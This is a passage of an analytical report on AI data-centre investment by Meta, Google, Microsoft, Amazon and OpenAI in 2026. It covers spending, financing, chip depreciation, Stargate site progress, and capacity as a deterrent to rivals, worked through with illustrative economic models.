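| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | to "continue investing aggressively" |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' accounts, with Microsoft's quarters added up to match the calendar year. The guidance for 2026 and 2027 comes from the companies' October 2026 results, as reported in *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and a results statement from Meta (2026). None of the companies gave a number for 2027.

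Some of the growth in spending doesn't add computing power. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Amazon's total also includes spending on robots and satellites.

Until recently, the four paid for their data centres mostly with cash from advertising, software and cloud computing. In the third quarter of 2026, only Microsoft reported having cash left over after its investments, at $18.6 billion. Meta was $2.1 billion short. Alphabet was $9.1 billion short, though IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) notes that this included a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months.

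Profits from older businesses no longer cover the full cost of building, so the companies are raising the rest from outside investors. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in that quarter. Meta is developing a one-gigawatt site in El Paso with the investment firm BlackRock, and plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to raise capital. The companies' profits still make it easy for them to borrow.

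### Where the chips are and who uses them

The companies have arranged their sites quite differently. Adding up the sites in the June timeline from Epoch AI gives these rough totals for the middle of 2026:

| Owner | Sites with chips running | Total H100 equivalents | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 1.8 million | Pryor, 310,000 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1.7 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 740,000 |
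| Meta | 5 | 1.5 million | Prometheus, 760,000 |
| Amazon | 3 | 1.1 million | New Carlisle, 690,000 |

These figures are minimums, because Epoch AI doesn't track every site. Google had the largest total, although its largest site was less than half the size of the other companies' largest sites. It spreads its chips, many of them TPUs, over many sites. Four of these, in Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln and Council Bluffs, are fairly close together in Nebraska and Iowa and held about 510,000 H100 equivalents between them.

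The next sites concentrate more computing power in one place. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, had no chips running in mid-2026, but Epoch AI projected that it would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, almost five times as many as Prometheus, in Ohio. Epoch AI also projected 2 million at Google's Goodnight site in Texas by October 2027. Such projections can be badly off. In the same timeline, Prometheus was to reach a million by October 2026, but in late November Epoch AI estimated that it had 770,000.

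Epoch AI also lists the users of many of these sites. Meta is the only listed user of its own sites. Anthropic, in which both Amazon and Google own stakes, is the listed user of all three Amazon sites. OpenAI shares both Fairwater sites with Microsoft.

**Meta** uses its chips mainly to train its Muse models, choose which posts and advertisements to show, and run AI assistants. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said a substantial amount of its computing power goes to training models "to be a leading lab". He was also considering offers from companies that wanted to rent Meta's capacity for significantly more than Meta had paid. Meta was also buying capacity from others, and Amazon lists Meta among the customers with new cloud agreements.

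**Google** needs chips for its Gemini models, for search and advertising, and for cloud customers, including Anthropic. Its quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that sales of Google's TPU chips had become a meaningful part of the cloud business. Google also rents GPUs from SpaceX.

**Microsoft** uses most of its capacity to serve customers of Azure, its cloud service, and to run its Copilot assistants. An analyst on its October earnings call estimated that OpenAI accounted for 11% of Microsoft's revenue, or about $10 billion in the quarter. Microsoft also trains models, but Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said it aimed to match leading models three to six months after their release, at a fraction of the training cost.

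**Amazon** comes closest of the four to only renting out computing power. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion in the quarter. It offers its customers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Why executives would rather build too much

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument on an earnings call in July 2024. He said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, and that if Google overbuilt, it would still find uses for the infrastructure.

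Zuckerberg made a bolder version of the argument on the podcast *Access* in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that he saw more risk in being too slow. A month later he told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). In his worst case, as paraphrased in Briefly's *Meta earnings recap* (2025), Meta would have built some capacity early and would have to absorb the depreciation.

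Both men are comparing two kinds of mistake, and the comparison can be put into numbers. Suppose a company must choose its capacity before it knows how much demand there will be. Each gigawatt it turns out to lack costs it $20 billion in forgone profit, and each gigawatt that sits idle costs it $10 billion. These numbers are illustrative. Call F the probability that demand will fall below the capacity already planned. One more gigawatt then gains 20 with probability 1 − F and loses 10 with probability F. The company should keep adding capacity until the two balance:

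(1 − F) × 20 = F × 10, so F = 20 ÷ (20 + 10) ≈ 67%

It should build to the 67th percentile of its demand forecast, the level it thinks demand has a one-in-three chance of exceeding. Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many will sell.

The illustrative numbers are fairly close to 2026 prices. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. If the owner writes off the $26 billion of servers and networking over five years and the rest over fifteen, and its capital costs 8% a year, an idle gigawatt costs about $9 billion a year. Anthropic's original lease from SpaceX was $15 billion a year for GPUs that need at least 0.46 gigawatts, or at most $32 billion a year per gigawatt. Subtracting the $9 billion and perhaps $1 billion for electricity and staff leaves up to $22 billion a year in forgone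 profit.

The answer is sensitive to these inputs. In the next table, a gigawatt in use earns $30 billion a year after running costs and costs $10 billion to own, except where a row lists a different figure. The last column assumes the company's forecast is a bell curve centred on 10 gigawatts with a standard deviation of 3.

| Assumption | Cost of a missing gigawatt | Cost of an idle gigawatt | Percentile | Capacity to build |
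|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 billion | $10 billion | 67th | 11.3 GW |
| Surplus capacity can earn back half its cost | $20 billion | $5 billion | 80th | 12.5 GW |
| Chips last three years instead of five | $16.5 billion | $13.5 billion | 55th | 10.4 GW |
| Earnings per gigawatt halve | $5 billion | $10 billion | 33rd | 8.7 GW |
| Falling behind also loses a new market worth $30 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | 83rd | 12.9 GW |

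Pichai and Zuckerberg seem to have the second and fifth rows in mind, but the fourth is the worrying one. If earnings per gigawatt halve, a company that would otherwise have been right to build more than it expected to need should have built less, even if its own demand doesn't change.

The calculation also implies, though executives mention this less often, that a company building to the 67th percentile should have idle capacity about two times in three. Yet all four companies have been reporting shortages. CRN's *Google CEO On Being ‘Supply Constrained,’ Gemini 3 Wins, AI Sales* (2026) quotes Pichai saying that Google was "supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity". Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet 2026 demand. Either demand kept exceeding the companies' forecasts, or they could not get everything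 they ordered, or they had been building more cautiously than they should have by their own argument.

### The same forecast at every company

The calculation treats each company's demand as independent of the others'. If all four make the same mistake, they will have surplus capacity at the same time, and the price of renting it will collapse just when they need customers for it. Zuckerberg's fallback of renting out chips works when one company has too many, as SpaceX has shown, but it would work much less well if Meta, SpaceX and several cloud providers tried it in the same year.

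Many American telecom companies made such a mistake in the late 1990s, when they laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, or growing about twelvefold a year. The claim came largely from WorldCom, whose subsidiary carried much of the traffic. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was doubling roughly once a year. Most of the new fibre was still unused when WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

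The AI companies' forecasts are not independent either. OpenAI is a large customer of Microsoft and has signed a new agreement with Amazon, and Anthropic buys from Amazon and Google. If one of these developers overestimates its growth, the error affects more than one builder's plans. The builders also rent from each other, so part of the demand a cloud company reports comes from another builder's temporary shortage of computing capacity.

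The usual reply is that companies report shortages, and these reports deserve some weight. In mid-2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected supply constraints to ease within the financial year. By October she had changed her mind, and Directions on Microsoft (2025) quotes her as saying, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." A year later she said demand still exceeded supply.

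Executives who are asking investors to accept huge spending have a strong incentive to say that customers are waiting. Prices are better evidence of demand because someone else has to pay them. Google presumably would not have paid SpaceX's high rent if it had suitable chips idle, and Microsoft reported higher revenue per token than it had expected.

But these prices reflect demand in 2026, and a site like Hyperion will serve customers in 2028. Demand may keep growing while the need for chips grows more slowly. Microsoft raised the throughput of its Copilot systems by more than 50% in one quarter and found underused ordinary processors that it could rent out. It spent about $5 billion less than planned that quarter because deliveries were late, yet Azure grew 48%, faster than expected. One quarter is weak evidence about a multi-year building plan, but it suggests that being a gigawatt short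 can cost a company less than the gigawatt would rent for, since engineers can sometimes find part of the capacity in existing buildings.

### Chips age faster than rails

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is the more encouraging precedent. Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of line in 1846 alone. Promoters never built about a third of the mileage authorised in those years, and many investors lost their money, but the lines that opened carried trains for generations. Fibre also outlasted the companies that laid it, and later internet businesses used it cheaply.

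Much of an AI data centre will not last long. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, or $34 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. A year earlier the share was about half, according to Converge Digest, and Microsoft expected its long-lived assets to earn money over the next 15 years. If the four companies overbuild now, they will be left with buildings and power connections that are still useful, but with ageing chips.

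Nobody knows how fast the chips will lose their value, and the companies' estimates differ. Starting in January 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. A longer expected life raises reported profit by spreading the cost over more years.

If computation per watt keeps improving by 40% a year, a new chip will do about five times as much with the same electricity after five years, and an owner short of power might replace an old chip long before it broke. The best evidence that chips stay useful for longer is that Anthropic agreed to rent the older ones in Colossus 1. But it did so during a shortage, and an old chip can be worth very little when customers can get a new one.

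Meta has a sensible way to limit this risk. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, told analysts that the company was maximising its capacity for 2026 and 2027. She said that for 2028 and later, it was constructing buildings and networks but delaying decisions about servers until it could see what it needed.

On the assumptions above, the parts of a site other than servers and networking cost $12 billion per gigawatt, or about $2 billion a year if they stand empty. If being a gigawatt short of buildings costs Meta as much as being a gigawatt short of computing capacity, the same formula gives 20 ÷ (20 + 2), the 91st percentile. In the bell-curve example, Meta should prepare buildings and power for about 14 gigawatts and fill only about 11 at first. This only works if Meta can get chips quickly when demand appears, which no company could count on in 2026. Still, this approach answers part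 of the overbuilding objection, and it means outsiders can infer less about future computing capacity from an announced site than its full size suggests.

The companies could also survive building too much, the mistake that bankrupted the fibre builders. Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. That protects its creditors better than its shareholders, who would still have paid for the idle chips. Investors were worried by the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its October results, their worst one-day drop ever. Microsoft had spent less than planned and still had cash left over, and its shares rose 2.6% after hours, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

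### Defending a business or racing for the best model

These companies might be spending such huge sums to compete to build the most capable model, or to keep their cloud customers or sell more advertising. These motives often lead to identical data centers, so the best evidence of a company's motive is how it uses scarce chips.

Microsoft mostly looks like a company defending and extending its existing business. When its engineers freed some GPU capacity in the third quarter, it gave more of it to customers of Foundry, its service for building AI applications. It opened 24 data centres on five continents in those three months, which suits serving customers far better than a single training run. Nadella said he wanted a broad business rather than one that depended on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity". He does want to keep some chips for Microsoft's own models, and in CRN Asia's *Microsoft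 Q1 earnings* (2025) he explains that Microsoft turned down some business partly because "we have to fund our own R&D and model capability". But Microsoft is not trying to win the race, since it plans to be three to six months behind.

Amazon's motives look similar. Its largest sites serve Claude, so in defending its cloud business it has given Anthropic, a frontier developer, some of the biggest clusters in the world. A cloud provider can speed up competition between frontier developers even if it doesn't want the best model itself.

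Google is spending on AI both to compete in the cloud and to develop frontier models. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth* describes the spending as critical for competing with Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud, and Google would be unlikely to sell TPUs to Anthropic if it cared only about Gemini. In October, Pichai also told analysts that a new Gemini model had put Google back at the frontier.

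Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by its existing business. AI does help its advertising, and Li reported that better models had increased conversions, the purchases and other actions that follow an advertisement. Meta's quarterly revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier. If AI had caused the entire rise, which is far too generous an assumption, it would have added about $54 billion a year, compared with some $140 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If AI caused a quarter of the rise, the extra revenue would not cover the depreciation.

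The rest of Meta's case depends on products that barely existed in 2026, such as personal assistants for billions of people. Li said that Meta could use the capacity for AI products even if its models were not at the frontier, but that frontier models would open new markets. Zuckerberg said it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's computing power for a short-term profit when Meta could build more valuable "intelligence" on top of it. He may be right, but Meta is giving up certain income from renting it out for a lead it may not gain.

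A fall in demand would distinguish the motives much better than a shortage does. A company defending its cloud or advertising business should cut back when its customers do, while one racing for the best model should protect its training budget and leave other users with less computing power, at least while it thinks a rival is ahead.

Until then, the most useful evidence would be a breakdown of each company's computing power into training, its own products and rentals, but none of the four publishes one. Alphabet comes closest by reporting a loss of $7.7 billion in the third quarter, which it attributed primarily to AI research and development outside its main divisions. This loss is not really comparable with Alphabet's capital expenditure in the same quarter, which was about seven times as large, because the chips it bought then will be recorded as costs over several years and in several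 divisions.

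## OpenAI and Stargate: what announced capacity tells rivals

OpenAI has no profitable older business to pay for its data centres. In 2025 it took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It therefore needs other companies to agree to build most of its computing power and investors to agree to cover its losses, which gives it a reason to talk about capacity long before that capacity exists. A competitor that hears these announcements and believes OpenAI will soon have 30 gigawatts might hurry to order more chips, or decide that it can't keep up.

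### Seven sites, one of them running

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined President Trump and the leaders of SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes it as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI, including $100 billion "immediately". Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that the first $100 billion was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. The partners expected five sites at first and eventually as many as 20, according to ITPro's *Stargate project*.

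Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began eight months before the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 2024 and the first working building to September 2025. Two buildings were running by the end of 2025 and four by late May 2026. On 10 September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, to OpenAI.

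The November figure of 824 megawatts is less certain because Epoch AI had no satellite image later than July and assumed that the last two buildings would take as long to finish as an earlier one had. If the estimate is right, the campus passed a gigawatt of total site power around November. That is about four months later than Epoch AI projected in 2025, a small delay for a project of this size.

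The other sites are much further behind. The table combines Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, *OpenAI Stargate*, with later news about Abilene and New Mexico. Planned power is for the whole site, including cooling.

| Site | Planned power | Latest reported state | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered (September), the rest probably running (November) | On-site gas and grid |
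| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roof going onto the first of ten buildings (April) | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations (April), still under construction (September) | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof of the first building (April) | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations (April) | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations (April) | Grid |
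| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (April) | Grid |

Epoch AI expected all of these sites to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, except Abilene and Lordstown, which had no completion date. Together, the sites would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, as much AI computing power as the world had at the end of 2025.

Even all seven sites may not add up to $500 billion. At Epoch AI's price of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, they would cost roughly $260 billion to $300 billion, so reaching $500 billion would take more sites or more expensive chips. By the same method, Abilene has cost about $31 billion, or 6% of the $500 billion, after nearly half of the four years, though the partners have also spent money on the unfinished sites.

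Journalists and analysts have sometimes mistaken plans for working capacity. When OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites in September 2025, Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) credited Abilene alone with 5.5 gigawatts, a figure that was probably the total for several planned sites. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capacity that week at 103 megawatts.

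OpenAI has since made two more large agreements. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio for 20 years from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). In November it agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from TensorWave, a cloud company. The next table shows the kinds of capacity side by side. Some overlap, so they should not be added together.

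| Kind of capacity | Amount | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2030 | 30 GW | April 2026 |
| Leased, southern Ohio | 10 GW | August 2026 |
| Under construction, six Stargate sites | up to 8.4 GW of site power | April 2026 |
| Contracted from TensorWave | 0.46 GW, from 2027 | November 2026 |
| Working, all OpenAI's suppliers | 1.9 GW | end of 2025 |
| Working, Abilene | 0.62 GW of IT power confirmed, 0.82 GW estimated | September and November 2026 |

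### A larger bill and a smaller loss

OpenAI has revised its spending plans about as often as its list of sites. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, less than half of what it had originally promised, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. By July the figure was $856 billion, according to a presentation that OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal and that the Financial Times obtained. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) warns that part of the 43% increase may reflect a change of definition, because the July figure also covers infrastructure.

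An average of $171 billion a year would roughly equal Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026. OpenAI projected revenue of only $36 billion for 2026, rising to $350 billion in 2030. Yet its forecast of cash burn through 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the buildout. If Oracle buys the servers and OpenAI rents them, Oracle pays up front and OpenAI pays over several years.

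OpenAI still needs a great deal of money from investors. Veja's *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early November the company had raised $11 billion in the first part of a new funding round and had cut its target from at least $30 billion to at most $20 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, denied that the company had scaled back its ambitions. Even $20 billion would cover only about 7% of the projected cash burn.

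### Why Nvidia and AMD help OpenAI buy their chips

Some of the remaining money comes from chip suppliers through vendor financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer who then buys its products. Nvidia and AMD made different arrangements of this kind with OpenAI in the autumn of 2025.

Nvidia signed a letter of intent to buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI shares, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The investment would have come to $10 billion per gigawatt, almost 40% of the $26 billion that Epoch AI estimates servers and networking cost. AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each, in stages as OpenAI installed up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. OpenAI could sell those shares to help pay for the chips, so the arrangement is a discount paid in AMD stock.

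OpenAI's partnerships with Nvidia and AMD have both continued, but on different terms or at a smaller scale. Nvidia put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round in early 2026. In the Ohio project, it is backing the financing of the first 5 gigawatts and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, in return for becoming the exclusive chip supplier. The TensorWave contract builds on the AMD partnership, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, but its 457 megawatts are less than a tenth of the 6 gigawatts originally planned.

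AMD had also agreed to provide credit support for a different TensorWave project, a lease of up to 650 megawatts from the developer Fermi in Texas. Fermi ended that agreement after the parties missed the deadline for completing it.

A supplier can gain from such deals even if it earns little on the investment, because it sells more chips, keeps its list price and makes it harder for a competing chip maker to win the customer. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and future orders. Lucent and other telecom equipment makers lost loans and future orders this way when many of the customers they had lent to in the late 1990s went bankrupt.

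Vendor financing makes announced capacity more believable in one way, because the supplier is risking its own money. But Nvidia profits from the order its money makes possible, so its backing is weaker evidence of demand for OpenAI's products than a bank loan of the same size would be.

### "Compute is the ballgame"

OpenAI made its most direct comparison with a rival in April 2026, in a memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI wrote that it had already identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned to have 30 by 2030. A person familiar with the plans told taekim that OpenAI could see where another 14 would come from. That leaves about 8 gigawatts of the target without a known source.

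| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic, as estimated by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | | 3–4 GW |
| 2027 | | 7–8 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW (planned) | |

OpenAI called its growth "materially ahead and widening". The headline numbers exaggerate the lead, because OpenAI's 30 gigawatts are for 2030 and the 7 to 8 it estimates for Anthropic are for 2027. If OpenAI grew steadily from 1.9 gigawatts to 30, at about 74% a year, it would have 5.7 gigawatts at the end of 2027, less than its estimate for Anthropic.

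Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year. To have even 10 gigawatts by April 2027, it would need to add more than 8 in about fifteen months, after adding 1.3 in 2025. This looks very optimistic because most of Stargate is not due until late 2028, although OpenAI has other suppliers besides the Stargate partners.

OpenAI used the numbers to argue that "compute is now a product constraint". It wrote that a developer without enough chips would eventually struggle to improve its products and serve its customers, whereas OpenAI could keep offering its tools to hundreds of millions of people. This was partly true. Taekim, who agreed with the memo, found that Claude was often unavailable because too many people were using it. But Anthropic had just announced that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at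 the end of 2025. The chip shortage was a sign of this rapid growth and had not yet stopped it.

That announcement came two days before the memo, and Anthropic had also just presented a new model, Claude Mythos. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been saying publicly since December that some unnamed competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks with their spending. OpenAI's investors had reason to wonder whether the smaller spender was winning. The memo, which was sent to them and probably meant mainly for them, responded to that concern.

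A few days later Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, made similar claims in a memo to staff, which Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) describes. She repeated the phrase about a widening lead and called Anthropic's failure to acquire enough computing power a "strategic misstep", according to Universe of AI's *OpenAI's internal memo just leaked. And they are scared of Anthropic*. The claim that Anthropic is short of computing power might encourage salespeople who keep losing customers to Claude.

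The Stargate launch was also aimed at the US government. OpenAI promised to "secure American leadership in AI", and Trump spoke at the launch of keeping AI infrastructure in the United States because China was a competitor.

The July presentation seems to have been aimed at suppliers. A company deciding whether to build for OpenAI wants evidence of years of demand, while shareholders worried about overspending want a lower figure. OpenAI gave its investors a figure of $600 billion in February, as a sign of moderation, and five months later put $856 billion in a document for a computing deal. The change in definition may explain some of the difference, and OpenAI's plans may simply have grown. Still, announcing a large target can make it easier to reach if it persuades utilities and equipment makers to expand.

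Rivals are the hardest audience to judge. OpenAI must have known that a memo to its investors would reach the press. Bloomberg and CNBC obtained it within days. Anthropic responded by telling Bloomberg about its "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" and a new agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom, its largest computing commitment up to then. If OpenAI hoped to discourage Anthropic from buying chips, it failed immediately. Economists have worked out when this kind of deterrence can succeed.

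### When capacity keeps a rival out

Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established company might build more capacity than it needs to deter others from entering its market. If a rival appeared, the company could use the extra capacity to sell more at a lower price, and the rival would lose money. In 1980 Avinash Dixit pointed out that such a price war hurts both sides, so the threat works only if fighting would be the company's best choice once the rival has entered. Capacity matters because its cost is sunk, meaning the owner cannot get the money back whatever it does next.

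Suppose a rival must pay 3 to enter a market. If the incumbent accommodates it by keeping prices up, the rival earns 5, for a profit of 5 − 3 = 2. If the incumbent fights, the rival earns only 1, for a loss of 2. The rival should therefore enter only if it expects the incumbent to accommodate it.

Suppose the incumbent earns 10 if it has the market to itself, 5 if it accommodates a rival, and 6 if it fights, but fighting requires extra capacity that costs 4.

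| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights | Its best choice after entry | Rival's profit from entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra capacity yet | 5 | 6 − 4 = 2 | accommodate | 2 |
| Extra capacity already sunk | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | fight | −2 |

If the incumbent has only announced the capacity, it would rather share the market than fight once a rival enters, and a rival who understands this will enter. If the incumbent has already built the capacity, the 4 it spent can't be recovered, and fighting earns more than sharing. The rival therefore stays out, and the incumbent earns 10 − 4 = 6, more than the 5 it would earn by sharing the market.

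Economists distinguish cheap signals from costly ones. A company can announce 30 gigawatts of capacity whether or not it intends to build it, so a rival learns very little from the announcement alone. Paying for chips is a costly signal because a company that was bluffing would not want to spend the money.

A rival may also be unsure whether the capacity exists. If p is the probability that it does, the rival's expected profit is 2(1 − p) − 2p, or 2 − 4p. In this example, the rival should enter whenever it thinks p is below one half. To deter entry, an incumbent therefore needs to make its capacity visible.

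An incumbent's threat to fight a rival is also weaker if it could accommodate the rival and rent out its extra capacity instead. If the rent is r, accommodating earns 1 + r and fighting earns 2, so the incumbent will accommodate once r is above 1, a quarter of what the capacity cost.

Companies rarely seem to hold spare capacity to keep rivals out. Marvin Lieberman looked for this strategy in 38 chemical product industries in the 1980s and found very few cases.

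### How well OpenAI fits the model

The capacity at Abilene is real. Satellite images also show construction at the other sites, but the rest of the 30 gigawatts consists of leases, plans and locations that OpenAI has not made public.

An incumbent needs spare capacity to make a credible threat against a rival. OpenAI told its investors that computing power was limiting the industry's products. If customers already use all of OpenAI's chips, it can't respond to a rival's expansion by selling much more service at low prices. The closest thing to a threat in the memo is OpenAI's remark that more capacity lets it be "more generous with builders", the programmers who make products with its models. Low prices and high usage limits would put pressure on Anthropic, but only once OpenAI had enough chips to sustain them.

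Outsiders can easily misjudge how much of a site's computing capacity is running, even with satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI had both when its survey of 17 April 2026 reported that four buildings were operating at Abilene, the best-known site in the country. Five days later Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running, which is what two buildings use, and Epoch AI later moved the opening of the other two to late May. The survey had overestimated Abilene's working capacity by a factor of two.

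The contracts are even harder to see. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, but that Altman has said it won't happen in 2026. Competitors therefore can't look up how much OpenAI must pay if it backs out of its contracts, which they would need to know to tell a commitment from a plan.

OpenAI fits worst on resale. SpaceX rented out Colossus, apparently at a profit, so r was well above the threshold in the example. In a second case, at Abilene, OpenAI planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Oracle and SoftBank, which are to own the hardware at the seven sites according to the 2025 announcements, could presumably also find other tenants if OpenAI left.

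A long lease might commit OpenAI to its capacity more firmly than ownership commits SpaceX, because OpenAI could owe rent even on idle chips. But if it could sublet those chips, it would not need to fight a price war. In a glut, nobody wants to rent spare chips, so whoever holds them may as well use them to undercut competitors. Stargate is therefore more likely to deter rivals if demand disappoints than during a shortage.

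Anthropic isn't really an entrant either. In the example, a rival that has already paid its 3 earns 1 by staying, even in a price war, and nothing by leaving, so it stays. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A competitor with those obligations has little to gain from backing down. The model applies better to companies that haven't yet built their first large cluster. OpenAI's plans may have discouraged some of them, but this is hard to confirm because companies that never entered leave little evidence.

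### Late power and hostile voters

OpenAI's plans have become less believable because of construction problems that have little to do with its intentions. Tangermann cites reporting by Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron that developers had delayed or cancelled about half of the data centres due to open in the United States, largely because of rising costs and shortages of electrical components. That figure includes projects that are only a few months late, so it doesn't mean that half of OpenAI's planned capacity will never be built.

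PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and a dozen other states, also fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement in its auction for 2028–29, according to figures collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. OpenAI's Ohio campus would use 10,000 megawatts at full size. At least three of the seven Stargate sites rely on their own gas plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection, though this probably costs more.

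Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that by September 2026 both companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts to meet immediate demand while the gigawatt projects lagged. Matching Abilene would take 27 to 41 such sites, and they are useful for inference but not for a giant training run. The search is better evidence of OpenAI's position than its 2030 target, because a company with plenty of chips on the way would have little reason to look for sites this small.

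How much a delay weakens deterrence depends on its length. Suppose the rival in the example would earn its 5 evenly over five years, or 1 a year, but only 0.2 a year once the incumbent's capacity arrives and the price war starts. If the capacity takes t years to arrive, the rival earns t + 0.2(5 − t), which exceeds its entry cost of 3 when t is more than two and a half years. A four-month delay, like the one at Abilene, changes almost nothing. But when OpenAI sent its memo, most of the Stargate capacity was already more than two and a half years from completion, so by these illustrative numbers a rival could have ignored that capacity even without further delays.

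Further delays became more likely in November. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats who had promised to pause new permits and tighten construction rules won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres*. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned American capacity is in states where the results may bring new restrictions, according to Veja. Stargate is similarly exposed, with 4.4 of its roughly 9.6 planned gigawatts in Texas, although Abilene is nearly finished and the other two Texas sites are under construction.

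The opposition had been growing for months. Gallup found in March that 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. In the second quarter, local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents near the Michigan site have complained about its effects on the grid and water supply, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) reports.

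After the election, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, accepted that some projects might be late. Friar said the company would keep investing to meet demand and get the computing power it needed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Both statements can be true, but a rival trying to predict OpenAI's capacity in 2028 should pay more attention to Lehane's, because he was conceding something OpenAI would rather not admit.

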